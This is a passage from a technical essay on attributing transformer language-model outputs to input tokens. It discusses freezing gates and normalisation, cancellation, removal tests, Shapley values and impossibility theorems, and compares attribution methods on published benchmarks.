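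Gates can also change which tokens dominate a hidden state. Suppose token A contributes 3 to one neuron with a bias of −3.5, and token B contributes 1 to another neuron with no bias. A contributes more, but its neuron stays off, so only B affects the MLP's output. The MLP has changed the mixture of token contributions without moving information between positions.

*Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers Through the Lens of Attention Maps* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2023) measures how much the MLP changes the ranking of source contributions. For each layer, it maps how much every source position contributes to every hidden state before and after the MLP, using the length of each source's vector. The amount of change is 1 minus the rank correlation between the two maps, so 0 means that the ranking stayed the same.

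| Average change in the map, over layers | BERT-Base | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| From the MLP | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| From normalisation | 0.27 | 0.38 |

In BERT, the MLPs changed the map most in layer 3 and layers 9 to 11. The connections they strengthened most included those between pieces of the same word and between words in a fixed expression. This strengthening was only weakly correlated with how often the words occur together, with correlations between 0.06 and 0.14.

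Later components undo much of this change. In most layers, the residual vector that bypasses the MLP is more than twice as long as the MLP's output, so adding the two moves the map back towards what it was. The next normalisation step shrinks the few coordinates in which the MLP's output is largest. When Kobayashi and colleagues ignored the 1% of coordinates that normalisation shrinks most, the MLP's effect on the map fell by more than half in BERT, to 0.09, and almost to zero in GPT-2, to 0.02. A method that stops after the MLP would therefore overestimate how much the MLP changes the final mixture.

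To divide each neuron's output among the sources, Kobayashi and colleagues use integrated gradients with a baseline of zero. This is less different from freezing the gate than it sounds. If a neuron computes $g(s)$ from the sum $s$ of its inputs, and $g(0) = 0$, then input $x_j$ receives

$$x_j \int_0^1 g'(\alpha s)\, d\alpha = x_j\, \frac{g(s)}{s}$$

The factor $g(s)/s$ is the gate's value on the original input, so the result is the same as in a frozen pass. If we count the bias as an input in the example above, we get 1, 1 and −1.5 again.

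We get a different answer if the bias stays in place while both inputs grow from zero to 1. The neuron then stays off for the first three quarters of the path and has a gradient of 1 for the last quarter, so each input receives 0.25. These equal shares add up to the output of 0.5, but removing either input still lowers the output by 0.5. The improvement came from the choice of baseline, and shares that sum to 0.5 cannot match two removal effects of 0.5 each.

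Freezing gates can still help predict large changes. In *RelP*, Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) tested this with activation patching, which replaces one component's output with its output from a different prompt and reruns the rest of the model. They used 100 pairs of prompts like the "Mary and John" one, with the two names swapped. Attribution patching estimates the same effects from ordinary gradients, without rerunning the model for each component. RelP instead estimates them using coefficients from a backward pass that freezes attention weights, normalisation scales and gates. Where a current model multiplies a gate by separate content, RelP gives half the credit to each.

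For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, RelP's estimates had a correlation of 0.956 with the measured effects, compared with 0.006 for ordinary gradients. The gap was especially large here, but RelP also did better on the other models tested, from Pythia-70M to Qwen2-7B. A possible reason, illustrated by the squared neuron at the start of the section, is that a gradient describes the effect of a tiny change, and swapping a component's whole output isn't tiny. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses the same frozen components and half rule, so the method is still used in research on newer models.

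### Normalisation

Suppose two components write vectors of length 3 and 4 to the residual stream, in perpendicular directions. Their sum, (3, 4), has length 5, and normalisation divides by this length to get (0.6, 0.8). If we remove the second vector, (3, 0) remains, and normalisation turns it into (1, 0). The first component's part therefore rises from 0.6 to 1.0, although the component itself did nothing different. A frozen pass keeps dividing by 5 and predicts no change in that part. (Real models also multiply by a constant and by learned weights, which doesn't affect the point.)

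*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) measured the size of this error at GPT-2 Small's final normalisation step. For each attention head, it compared the frozen estimate of the head's direct effect on the logit of the correct next token with the actual change in that logit when the head's output was subtracted and the result normalised again. Over 1,000 sequences, the average error was 49% of the average effect.

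Part of this error may not matter for predictions. GPT-2's raw logits are often around −100, so if removing a head makes the rest of the state 0.5% larger after normalisation, that alone could move a logit by 0.5. If most other logits move by the same amount, the probabilities barely change. Baroni and colleagues measured single logits, and the error might be smaller for the difference between two candidate tokens' logits.

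Some neurons in the last MLP affect the output probabilities through the normalisation scale. They write large vectors that raise or lower all logits about equally, so if the scale is held fixed, they do almost nothing to favour one token over another. But these vectors also make the hidden state longer, so normalisation shrinks everything else in it and the model becomes less confident. In GPT-2 Medium, fixing any of the three most important such neurons at its average activity increased the model's loss.

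Baroni and colleagues fix this by removing the nonlinearity from the model. They replace the varying scale at one normalisation step with a fixed average, train the model briefly until it recovers, and move on to the next step. After they did this throughout GPT-2 Small, the frozen estimate of a head's direct effect was exactly right, as it must be once the final step is linear. The loss on filtered text rose by 0.03 to 0.10, depending on model size.

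However, the repaired models behave differently from the originals. They are overconfident, and the confidence neurons in GPT-2 Medium no longer have any effect. The first token's hidden state also loses its unusual length, and the share of heads that use the first token as an attention sink falls from 55% to 45%. A trace of the repaired model is more exact, but it may not describe how the original worked.

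On 480 prompts, attribution patching's gradient-based estimates for the residual stream were also about as inaccurate without normalisation as with it. Baroni and colleagues conclude that other nonlinear components probably cause the errors. This is consistent with RelP's large gains from freezing attention and gates along with normalisation.

### Cancellation

If one source contributes +10 to a total and another contributes −9.5, the total is 0.5. The linear accounting is correct here. If these amounts are fixed, removing the first source lowers the total by 10. The problem arises when we convert the amounts to shares of the total, because dividing by 0.5 gives 2,000% and −1,900%.

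These shares are also unstable. If the second source changes to −9.6, the shares become 25 and −24. If it changes to −10.1, the total becomes negative and the shares become −100 and 101, so the shares swap signs even though each source still pushes in the same direction. Methods that pass credit backwards have to divide at every layer, so the instability can compound. Two such steps in a row can turn one unit of credit into 400.

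Oskin's measurements, described earlier, show that heavy cancellation is common in language models. Researchers have several ways to keep the shares under control:

| Rule | Share of +10 | Share of −9.5 | Sum | What it hides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divide by the total | 20.00 | −19.00 | 1.00 | How small the total is |
| Add 0.01 to the total | 19.61 | −18.63 | 0.98 | Very little, but it barely helps |
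| Floor of 0.8 times the absolute sum | 0.64 | −0.61 | 0.03 | The loss of 97% of the credit |
| Take absolute values | 0.51 | 0.49 | 1.00 | Which source opposed the result |
| Set negative amounts to zero | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | That there was any opposition |
| Increase positive amounts by 25% | 4.17 | −3.17 | 1.00 | The true balance between the two |

*A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* describes the small added number, which always has the same sign as the total and so moves the denominator away from zero. This number has little effect on an ordinary near-cancellation. UNPACK uses the floor. Ameisen and colleagues take absolute values when they rank the nodes in a graph, and mention setting negative amounts to zero as an alternative. The last rule is an example of relevance propagation's gamma rule, which deliberately favours positive contributions.

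Absolute values are reasonable for deciding which parts of a graph to look at, since a strong opposing source can be as informative as a supporting one. But they give the same shares as they would if both sources were positive and the total were 19.5. A floor keeps the signs, but some of the credit never reaches the tokens. When the signs and sizes matter, it's better to report the original +10 and −9.5 with the total.

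Methods that carry vectors forward, such as DecompX, can avoid dividing by the total at linear steps. Large opposing contributions from different tokens remain, but they are amounts rather than shares, so they don't multiply in this way.

### When freezing is harmless

Freezing is harmless for describing how the components combined on one particular run, because the calculation uses the same weights, gates and scales that the model used on that run. For a different input, the frozen pass is reliable only if those values stay the same or nearly the same.

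If A's value rises from 1 to 1.5 and nothing else about A changes, the selector's head outputs 1.45, exactly as the frozen pass predicts. For the neuron with two inputs of 1, the prediction stays exact as one input falls to 0.5, where the gate closes. Below 0.5, the real output stays constant, but the frozen pass predicts that the output will keep falling.

Normalisation has no such safe range in general. Doubling (3, 4) to (6, 8) leaves the normalised vector unchanged, but the frozen pass doubles it. The error is small when the changed component makes up little of the hidden state. If 100 components write perpendicular vectors of equal length, removing one makes the others about 0.5% larger after normalisation.

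In a complete language model, these errors build up from layer to layer. Golden writes that the matrices become extremely different a short distance from the original input. People change prompts by whole tokens, so tiny movements between embeddings may have little practical use, and each new prompt needs its own frozen pass.

Golden also deliberately applied a frozen matrix to a different prompt from the one it came from. The matrix came from an intermediate layer of Llama 3.1 8B on the words "The Golden Gate". Golden applied it to a prompt about visiting Arizona and blended the result into the model's hidden state. The model then wrote about hiking a trail in the Grand Canyon named after the Golden Gate Bridge. The matrix can therefore steer the model, but it brings in content from the original prompt.

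Ameisen and colleagues' perturbation tests suggest that a frozen model can get the direction of a change roughly right but its size badly wrong. They suspect the missing normalisation scales are responsible, since the frozen model, unlike the real one, doesn't rescale a disturbance at every layer.

Input-output economics has the same weakness when buyers switch suppliers. Suppose a carmaker bought half of its steel from mill A and half from mill B last year. A table with fixed coefficients describes those purchases exactly, but if A raises its price and the carmaker moves every order to B, the table still assigns half of the steel to A. Like the selector, which added no content to the head's output, the price added no steel to any car, but it determined which mill supplied the steel.

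Fixed coefficients work better when production volume changes but the mix of inputs doesn't. If the carmaker makes 10% more cars and keeps buying from both mills in the same proportions, the old table correctly predicts that it will buy 10% more steel from each. To predict the effect of the price rise, economists need a separate model of how buyers respond. We can instead run the transformer on the changed prompt and record the new attention weights directly.

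## Do traced contributions agree with what happens when tokens are removed?

When researchers change a prompt and rerun the transformer, it recomputes every attention weight, gate and normalisation scale, which avoids the errors caused by holding those values fixed. Researchers therefore usually check traced contributions against the effects of removing tokens. If a method credits a token with much of the output, but removing the token barely changes the output, the method looks wrong. However, removal doesn't always give a single answer either, so a disagreement might come from the removal rather than the trace.

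### Choosing what replaces the token

The simplest removal test is leave-one-out, which computes

$$\text{LOO}_i = f(x) - f(x_{\setminus i})$$

where $f(x)$ is the output on the full text and $x_{\setminus i}$ is the text without token $i$. It takes one extra run per token. Since it uses only the model's outputs, two networks that compute the same function always get the same results, which isn't true of AttnLRP.

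Researchers still have to decide what "without token $i$" means. Abnar and Zuidema's blank-out test replaces the token with a placeholder for unknown words. You et al. use the attention mask to stop other positions from attending to it. Jantsch et al. and Chen et al. replace its embedding with zeros. The replacement is called the baseline.

The choice can determine the result. For example, the attention head from the previous section reads from A (worth +1) or B (worth −1), depending on a selector token. Its output is 0.96 with the original selector.

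| Replacement for the selector | Head's output | Removal effect |
|---|---|---|
| A word that favours A just as strongly | 0.96 | 0 |
| A neutral word | 0 | 0.96 |
| A word that favours B just as strongly | −0.96 | 1.92 |

All three effects are correct, and each measures something different about the selector. Jin and colleagues showed with random replacements that the choice matters in real models too.

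Replacing a token's embedding with zeros isn't a neutral way to remove it, because no token has an all-zero embedding and the position doesn't stay empty. Attention soon adds information from other positions, and the next normalisation step scales the result up to the standard size.

### Redundant tokens

Suppose two sentences in a prompt both state the answer, and the model needs only one of them. We can write the output as $\min(1, x_1 + x_2)$, where $x_i$ is 1 if sentence $i$ is present and 0 if it isn't. Deleting either sentence leaves the output at 1, but deleting both lowers it to 0. Leave-one-out therefore gives each sentence an effect of zero, even though together they account for the whole output.

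The gate from the previous section, $\max(0, x_1 + x_2 - 1.5)$, has the opposite problem, because the two separate removal effects add up to twice the output. (Economists get a similar excess when they delete a country's trade flows one at a time.)

In *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) show redundancy in a real model. They gave Qwen3 32B multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity along with six background passages, and used a removal-based method called TracLLM to pick the three most important. Those three alone raised accuracy as much as all six did. But when they were removed, the other three passages, which TracLLM had ranked lower, still provided 56% of that gain.

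The credit a frozen pass gives to redundant inputs can depend on how the network computes a function. Suppose two inputs, each equal to 1, have the sum $s = 2$. If one unit computes $\min(1, s)$, freezing its gate at 1/2 gives each input 0.5. But a network could compute the same function as $1 - \max(0, 1 - s)$. The neuron is then off, so both inputs get zero and the constant gets all the credit.

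### The Shapley value

In 1953, the game theorist Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a joint payoff among the players who produced it. Imagine adding the tokens one at a time, in random order, and recording how much the output changes when each one arrives. A token's Shapley value is the average of that change over all possible orders:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{R}\big[v(P_i^R \cup \{i\}) - v(P_i^R)\big]$$

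Here $n$ is the number of tokens, $P_i^R$ is the group of tokens that arrive before token $i$ in order $R$, and $v$ is the payoff of a group, such as the model's output when only the group's tokens are present.

For the two redundant sentences, whichever comes first raises the output from 0 to 1, and the other adds nothing. Each comes first in one of the two orders, so each gets 0.5. With the gate, the first input added leaves the output unchanged and the second raises it by 0.5, so each gets 0.25.

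| Function, with both inputs at 1 | Effect of removing one | Effect of removing both | Shapley value of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\min(1, x_1 + x_2)$ | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| $(x_1 + x_2)/2$ | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| $x_1 x_2$ | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| $\max(0, x_1 + x_2 - 1.5)$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The first three functions have identical Shapley values, but removing one input lowers the output by 0, 0.5 or 1, depending on the function. The Shapley values alone therefore don't determine the removal effects.

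The case for Shapley values rests on a few axioms. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021), in *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations*, give three conditions for a fair division. A player who never changes the payoff gets nothing, two players who always change it by the same amount get equal shares, and a player's share of the sum of two payoffs is the sum of its shares of each. The Shapley value is the only division that meets these conditions and whose shares add up to the whole payoff. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky mention this last requirement separately and write that only the Shapley value meets the other three, but giving every player zero meets those too.

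The axioms determine how to divide a payoff, but someone must first choose what counts as a player, whether the payoff is a logit or a probability, and what baseline replaces absent tokens. Suppose a prompt contains the answer twice, once as a one-token word and once as a word that the model splits into two tokens. Either word is enough for the model to answer, but the second works only if both its tokens are present. If the players are words, each word gets 1/2. If they are tokens, the one-token word gets 2/3 and the other two tokens get 1/6 each. Counting tokens instead of words lowers the second word's total share from 1/2 to 1/3, although the model and the text are the same.

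Exact Shapley values also take a lot of computation. The tokens in a 20-token prompt can form more than a million groups, so researchers usually sample random orders. Most of the groups are texts with around half of their words missing, and such texts are rare in a language model's training data.

### Are attention flows Shapley values?

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky claim that attention flows are Shapley values when all the players come from the same layer. In their game, a group's payoff is the total flow that passes through its members. In their proof, they compute the maximum flow once, for the whole network. Blocking a token then removes only the flow that went through it, so each token's flow is its Shapley value.

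Metzger, Siber and colleagues (2022), in *Attention Flows for General Transformers*, point out that tokens in the same layer can compete for capacity further along. Their example has two tokens that each connect to a third position through a pipe of capacity 0.5. The only pipe out of that position also has a capacity of 0.5. Either token could fill it alone, so they are redundant in the same way as the two sentences. The Shapley values depend on how we define a group's payoff:

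| Payoff of a group | Payoff of both tokens | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|
| Their part of one fixed maximum flow | 0.5 | 0.5 and 0, or 0.25 and 0.25, or any other split of 0.5 |
| The maximum flow, solved again for each group | 0.5 | 0.25 and 0.25 |
| The sum of each member's separate maximum flow | 1.0 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

Attention flow, as Abnar and Zuidema defined it, computes a separate maximum for each token, so its scores are the Shapley values in the last row. Metzger and colleagues prove this and call the correspondence trivial. They are right, because any list of numbers, such as the number of letters in each word, gives the Shapley values of a game where a group's payoff is the sum of its members' numbers. Rollout scores are therefore Shapley values too, although Ethayarajh and Jurafsky claim they can't be.

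Also, none of these payoffs is the model's prediction. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky say that total flow reflects the model's confidence, but I don't think it can. The capacities leaving each position sum to 1, and the rollout amounts always form a valid flow of 1, so the maximum flow into a single final position is exactly 1 whatever the model predicts.

### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Two popular methods, SHAP (based on Shapley values) and integrated gradients, are both complete and linear. Completeness means that their scores add up to the difference between the actual output and the average output on the baseline. Linearity means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature gets the score it would get if its function were the whole model.

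Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that these properties make the scores an unreliable guide to how the model responds to changes in a feature. Suppose a model has a single feature, whose current value is 1 and whose baseline is 0. Completeness requires the score to be $f(1) - f(0)$. If $f(0) = 3$ and $f(1) = 1$, the score is −2, whether the function falls steadily from 3 to 1 or falls to 0.5 and is rising again when the feature reaches 1. A small increase in the feature from 1 lowers the output in the first case and raises it in the second.

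The proof extends this to many features by using models that depend on only one of them, for which linearity reduces the problem to the single-feature case. Bilodeau and colleagues can then produce any score they like by changing the function far from the current value, without altering the model's behaviour nearby. Someone who sees only the score can't reliably do better than guessing which behaviour the model has.

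The theorem needs several conditions:

- The baseline must include values outside the neighbourhood that we want to know about. A blank or all-zero baseline normally does.
- The class of possible models must be rich enough to combine any chosen behaviour nearby with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size usually are, but linear models aren't.
- The features must be continuous. Bilodeau and colleagues say that a similar proof works for discrete features with more than a few values.

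The guarantee is also worst-case, and a trained network might behave better than the models in the proof. But Bilodeau and colleagues also prove that for a family of simple models, $f(x) = ax^n - x$ with a random $a$, the sign of the score disagrees with the actual slope between 25% and 50% of the time. They also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing at whether to raise or lower a feature, and at whether the output was sensitive to it at all. Gradients and other local methods sometimes did better on tabular data, but on images every method was close to guessing.

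The theorem applies only indirectly to token removal, because it concerns small changes, whereas removal replaces a token with the baseline. In a model with one token, a complete score equals the removal effect. The two can differ only when at least two tokens interact, as in the table of four functions. DePass and AttnLRP also fall outside the theorem, because they divide the logit itself rather than its difference from a baseline.

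They have a similar weakness, though. An input can contribute the same amount to two neurons that respond differently when it changes, as with the squared neuron in the previous section. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what we want to know, then running the model on inputs with the relevant changes.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof of a different result. When features carry overlapping information, equally good models can rely on them to different degrees, so no ranking of the features can be both faithful to each model and stable, meaning the same for every model. For example, if one model relies mainly on feature 1 and another on feature 2, a faithful ranking has to put a different feature first for each. This matters if we want to know which features are important for a task in general, but tracing a prompt through one trained model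 doesn't require a ranking that holds for other models.

### How current methods score on removal tests

The most direct test compares a method's scores with leave-one-out scores, as You and colleagues did for AttnLRP, CP-LRP, rollout and integrated gradients on short film reviews (SST) and longer ones (IMDB).

They also removed tokens cumulatively, once from most to least important and once in the opposite order. If a ranking is good, the prediction should get much worse when the tokens ranked most important are removed first than when they are removed last. The "gap" below measures this difference, so higher is better.

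| Method | SST correlation | SST gap | IMDB correlation | IMDB gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 3.14 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |
| Rollout | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 1.47 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |

Rollout's correlations are far below the 0.71 that it reached on Abnar and Zuidema's grammar task.

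The most surprising result is leave-one-out's gap on IMDB, which is less than half of AttnLRP's or CP-LRP's even though leave-one-out scores are the actual effects of single removals. Redundancy is a likely reason. If a review calls a film both "dull" and "tedious", removing either word may change little, so leave-one-out ranks both low. If a method gives both words credit, they are removed early and the prediction changes more. A low correlation with leave-one-out is therefore not always a fault.

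Jantsch and colleagues tested their own method, Layer-wise Target Propagation, and several others on Llama 3.1 8B. They replaced the embeddings of the highest-scoring tokens with zeros and measured the remaining probability of the correct answer, which they call disruption. Then they kept only the highest-scoring tokens and measured it again, which they call recovery. They repeated this for different numbers of tokens. The table shows the recovery score minus the disruption score:

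| Method | Short factual prompts | Reading comprehension (SQuAD) | Film reviews (IMDB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 8.6 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Average attention from the last token | 19.2 | 72.4 | 11.5 |
| Rollout | 2.5 | 28.9 | 7.1 |
| Integrated gradients | 14.6 | 61.6 | 11.1 |
| Information Flow Routes | −4.3 | 12.4 | −0.5 |
| DePass | 16.3 | 59.2 | −15.8 |
| Layer-wise Target Propagation | 28.1 | 74.8 | 30.2 |

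Layer-wise Target Propagation did best on all three datasets. On reading comprehension, plain averaged attention came second, only 2.4 points behind and well ahead of DePass. A much more elaborate trace adds little when the answer sits in one short span and the last token attends to it. The gap between the methods is much larger on film reviews, where the evidence is spread over many words. Jantsch and colleagues attribute their method's advantage to crediting both the content that moves and what directs the movement.

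Random rankings scored about 85 on IMDB for both disruption and recovery, compared with 14 for disruption and 23 for recovery on the factual prompts. The reviews are redundant enough that the model can usually still judge one after losing much of it, so removing tokens does little damage under most rankings.

DePass had looked better in its original tests. Hong and colleagues masked its top-scoring tokens in Llama 2 13B, using the same factual prompts and sentences like the "Mary and John" one. They reported that this reduced the probability more than masking the top tokens from any of the gradient-based or attention-based methods they compared. But when they kept only the top tokens, all the methods did about equally well, with the attention-based ones slightly ahead.

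Chen and colleagues tested UNPACK on 300 sentences with GPT-2 Small, setting embeddings to zero in both orders and measuring the area between the two probability curves:

| Method | Area | Sentences with a positive area |
|---|---|---|
| UNPACK | 0.085 | 100% |
| Information Flow Routes | 0.084 | 99% |
| AttnLRP | 0.066 | 99% |
| CP-LRP | 0.049 | 91% |
| Random ranking | −0.001 | 49% |

Information Flow Routes nearly tied for first place here, but it did worse than a random ranking on two of Jantsch and colleagues' three datasets. Both teams set embeddings to zero, so the type of removal doesn't explain the difference, but they used different models, texts and implementations. A method's rank in one of these tests is weak evidence of its rank in another.

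Some details that affect the results have nothing to do with attribution. Chen and colleagues kept only sentences where the model confidently predicted a content word. Without this filter, two thirds of the predictions would have been line breaks and punctuation, which become more likely as the text becomes less coherent, so removing useful context would have looked like an improvement. Starting AttnLRP from GPT-2's raw logit instead of the centred one reduced its success rate from 99% of sentences to 6%.

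### UNPACK's control experiment

Chen and colleagues also tested whether UNPACK's scores for the model's components match the effects of removing them. They began with interaction scores, which measure how strongly a component's output affects what later components select. For attention, the interaction score is how much the component's contribution to the attention scores varies across source positions, because adding the same amount to every score leaves the attention weights unchanged. For MLPs, it is the length of the vector that the component adds to the neurons' inputs.

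To measure a component's causal effect, they subtracted its output from what all later attention blocks read, or from what all later MLPs read. They then recorded how much worse five Pythia models, with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, predicted 200 new sentences. Within each layer, the rank correlation between the scores and this drop in prediction quality averaged 0.72 to 0.86 for attention and 0.86 to 0.96 for MLPs, depending on the model.

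These are high correlations, but Chen and colleagues tested only five components per layer and chose them to cover a wide range of scores. With five items, swapping one neighbouring pair lowers a perfect rank correlation to 0.9. The scores clearly separate strong components from weak ones, but we learn less about components with similar scores.

Next, they tested the credit that UNPACK passes back from a particular prediction. They used the "Mary and John" task because Wang and colleagues had already mapped a circuit of 26 heads that performs it in GPT-2 Small, by replacing activations and measuring the effects. Some of these heads detect the repeated name, others suppress it, and others copy the remaining name to the output. Chen and colleagues started UNPACK at heads in this circuit and ranked the earlier heads that fed them. For all three connections they checked, the expected kind of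 head appeared in at least 95% of runs, with a median rank of 3 or better.

That ranking left out layer 0, whose heads took many of the top places when they were included. One of them supplied 13% of the credit that reached the name-copying heads, about nine times as much as the strongest head that suppresses the repeated name. Nothing in the original prompts shows that this is misleading.

Chen and colleagues therefore made a matched control for each prompt, with three different names so that there was no repetition to detect:

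| Head | Role in the circuit | Share of credit, repeated name | Share of credit, control |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Feeding the name-copying heads* | | | |
| Layer 0, head 8 | None | 13.3% | 13.6% |
| Layer 8, head 6 | Suppresses the repeated name | 1.5% | 0.6% |
| *Feeding the suppressing heads* | | | |
| Layer 0, head 11 | None | 13.9% | 14.4% |
| Layer 3, head 0 | Detects the repetition | 4.4% | 0.2% |
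| Layer 5, head 5 | Detects the repetition | 3.0% | 0.3% |

The heads from the known circuit lost most of their credit in control prompts without the task, while the layer-0 heads kept theirs. Chen and colleagues also counted how often each component appeared among the sources. Between layers 2 and 6, components that belonged to the tested connections appeared 30 to 70 percentage points less often in the controls. For other strong components, the drop was at most 19 points. The counts for layer 0 barely changed. The researchers conclude that layer-0 components act like a bias term, contributing to every prompt whatever the task.

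The early components still matter a great deal when the baseline is having nothing in their place. Removing the embeddings from what the MLPs read raised perplexity by more than 1,000 in every Pythia model, so the model can hardly work without them. They explain almost none of the change here because the baseline is a similar sentence without the repetition.

The control can also hide real parts of a circuit. Wang and colleagues identified head 1 in layer 0 as one of the heads that detect repeated tokens. Its share of the credit reaching the name-copying heads was 13.1% with the repeated name and 16.7% in the control. The head is active at every position, so the comparison can't distinguish its contribution to this task from its general contribution. Some tasks have no suitable control. Chen and colleagues had none for a task where GPT-2 completes "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the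 year 17" with a later year.

They used the same controls to check token scores. In the original sentence, the second "John" should do little to support "John" as the next word, because the model suppresses repeated names. The table gives the credit at this position as a percentage of all positive credit:

| Method | Control: the name there predicts itself | Control: that position, unrelated name as target | Repeated name predicts itself |
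|---|---|---|---|
| UNPACK | 23.9 | 8.7 | 7.3 |
| AttnLRP | 54.5 | −4.3 | 2.1 |
| CP-LRP | 73.9 | 2.5 | 26.2 |
| Information Flow Routes | 7.2 | 7.2 | 4.8 |

UNPACK gives the repeated name less credit than it gives an unrelated name in the same position, so the suppression cancels all the credit for copying. CP-LRP shows the weakest suppression of the three signed methods. This fits its design, because the suppression works partly by changing where later heads attend, and CP-LRP gives no credit for routing. Ignoring routing helped CP-LRP on short film reviews, but it seems to hurt when one token redirects attention to another.

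### When the model already knows the answer

Removing a document that supports an answer can have no effect because the model learned the same fact in training. For example, if the model has already learned that a command works in an old version of a software library, deleting documentation that says so from the prompt changes nothing.

To study this, Trinh and colleagues controlled what three models knew by fine-tuning them on a set of cybersecurity documents. They tested the models on 1,987 questions, each with three passages from those documents and three based on documents kept out of the fine-tuning. They compared how four attribution methods ranked the passages before and after fine-tuning, using a measure that gives most weight to the top of the list and equals 1 for identical rankings.

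The agreement ranged from 0.34 to 0.56. By my calculation, two random rankings of six passages would score about 0.33 on average, so in the worst cases the original ranking was almost entirely lost. Scores from the three methods that use the output's probability generally fell after fine-tuning. TokenShapley relies on hidden states, and its scores changed much less, though its rankings still shifted.

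Trinh and colleagues regard this instability as a failure, because a passage that supports an answer should get credit whether or not the model already knew it. I think this confuses whether the passage supports the answer with whether the model needs it. If the fine-tuned model can answer without the passage, a lower removal effect is correct. But we can't tell from removal whether the passage is relevant to the answer or whether the model read from it on that run.

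Trinh and colleagues also tried to use the scores to tell which passages the model had seen in fine-tuning. The best result was 52% correct, compared with 50% for guessing. None of the methods labels passages as seen or unseen, so they had to devise their own rules for converting scores into labels. Even when a passage was in the fine-tuning data, the model may not have answered a given question from memory.

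Removal-based tests can also favour removal-based methods. One common test deletes the top-ranked passage and measures the drop in the answer's log-probability, which is nearly the same quantity that the method AttriBoT estimates. On one set of questions with Qwen3 8B, AttriBoT scored 92 on this test and TokenShapley scored 3.5. When Trinh and colleagues instead judged the top three passages by the model's accuracy on the cybersecurity questions, TokenShapley scored higher, 0.53 to 0.42.

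### Tests with planted answers

Researchers can avoid these problems by planting something in the prompt, so that they know in advance what a good trace should find. Hong and colleagues planted false statements. They trained a probe to find a direction in the hidden states that indicates untruthfulness, and used DePass to trace activity in that direction back to the input tokens. They then masked the tokens that contributed most. An earlier method, TACS, masks the tokens whose own hidden states look untruthful.

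The comparison is a good test of whether mixing matters. TACS treats a late hidden state as belonging to the token at its position, whereas DePass follows its contents back to wherever they came from. The table shows the percentage of questions that each model answered correctly:

| Model and dataset | No false statement | False statement | Masked by TACS | Masked by DePass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
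| Llama 2 7B, CounterFact | 57.5 | 10.2 | 25.7 | 43.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, CounterFact | 60.6 | 3.3 | 16.0 | 59.2 |
| Qwen2 7B, CounterFact | 39.4 | 6.5 | 23.9 | 29.7 |
| Qwen2 7B, TruthfulQA | 77.2 | 47.3 | 68.4 | 64.9 |

DePass did better than TACS in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset that Hong and colleagues tested. The exceptions were two Qwen2 models on TruthfulQA. Masking any large part of a false statement would probably help somewhat, so the advantage over TACS is stronger evidence for tracing than the recovery itself. Both methods depend on the probe, and better tracing can't correct a probe that picks out the wrong direction.

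Planted answers can mislead if they describe the data rather than the model. Suppose a model must estimate a quantity whose true value is 5. One input is a noisy measurement, 7, and the other is the noise itself, 2. The model can get 5 by subtracting the noise. The noise alone carries no information about the true value, but replacing it with 0 would change the model's answer to 7. Statisticians call such an input a suppressor variable.

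*Explainable AI needs formalization* criticises Shapley values, integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation, among other methods, for giving credit to suppressor variables. The criticism is fair if we want to know which inputs carry information about the true value. But the model did use the noise to get from 7 to 5, so a trace of its computation should give the noise credit.

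## How can contributions be followed through text the model has written?

The removal tests and traces described so far mostly attribute the model's output to a prompt that someone else wrote. But a chatbot often writes hundreds or thousands of tokens of reasoning before it answers, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. These methods then attribute much of the answer to the model's own words, even though the model generated those words in response to the prompt.

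In *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) traced an answer by Qwen3 8B to a question about a long text. As the model's reasoning got longer, the reasoning's share of the credit for the answer rose from about 80% to over 90%. The 10% of prompt tokens with the most credit included 26% of the key evidence when the model answered directly, and less than 10% when it reasoned first. These figures come from a single example, but the cause is general.

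### Two routes through a written word

Suppose a prompt says that Ann has 3 apples, buys 4 more and then doubles her total. The model writes "7" and later "14". The prompt can affect "14" through the position of "7" in two ways.

One route runs through the stored hidden states. After writing "7", the model computes a hidden state at that position in every layer. Attention heads there bring in information from the prompt, so the state might encode that the total still has to be doubled, and later positions can use this information. Running the whole transcript through the model once gives the same hidden states as during generation, because the causal mask blocks attention to later text. Single-pass methods such as DePass can therefore trace this route back to the prompt.

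The other is the written route. The 3 and the 4 made "7" a likely next word, the model generated it, and its embedding entered the bottom layer like that of a typed word. Nothing in the pass connects that embedding to the 3 or the 4, so the trace attributes the contribution to "7" and goes no further back. The missing link is at the position before "7", where the final hidden state produced the scores used to select it.

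*DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) deliberately excludes the influence that prompt tokens have through the words the model writes. It scores the same response twice, once with the original prompt and once with the chosen prompt tokens replaced by an end-of-sequence marker. Because the response's words stay fixed, any change in its log-probability must come from positions that read the prompt directly or from stored states.

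They then split this change among the prompt tokens with a backward pass that replaces each gradient with the change in output divided by the change in input. When the input to the squared neuron from earlier goes from 0 to 3, this ratio is 3, whereas the gradient at 3 is 6. The token scores add up exactly to the measured change in log-probability.

### A Leontief inverse for generated text

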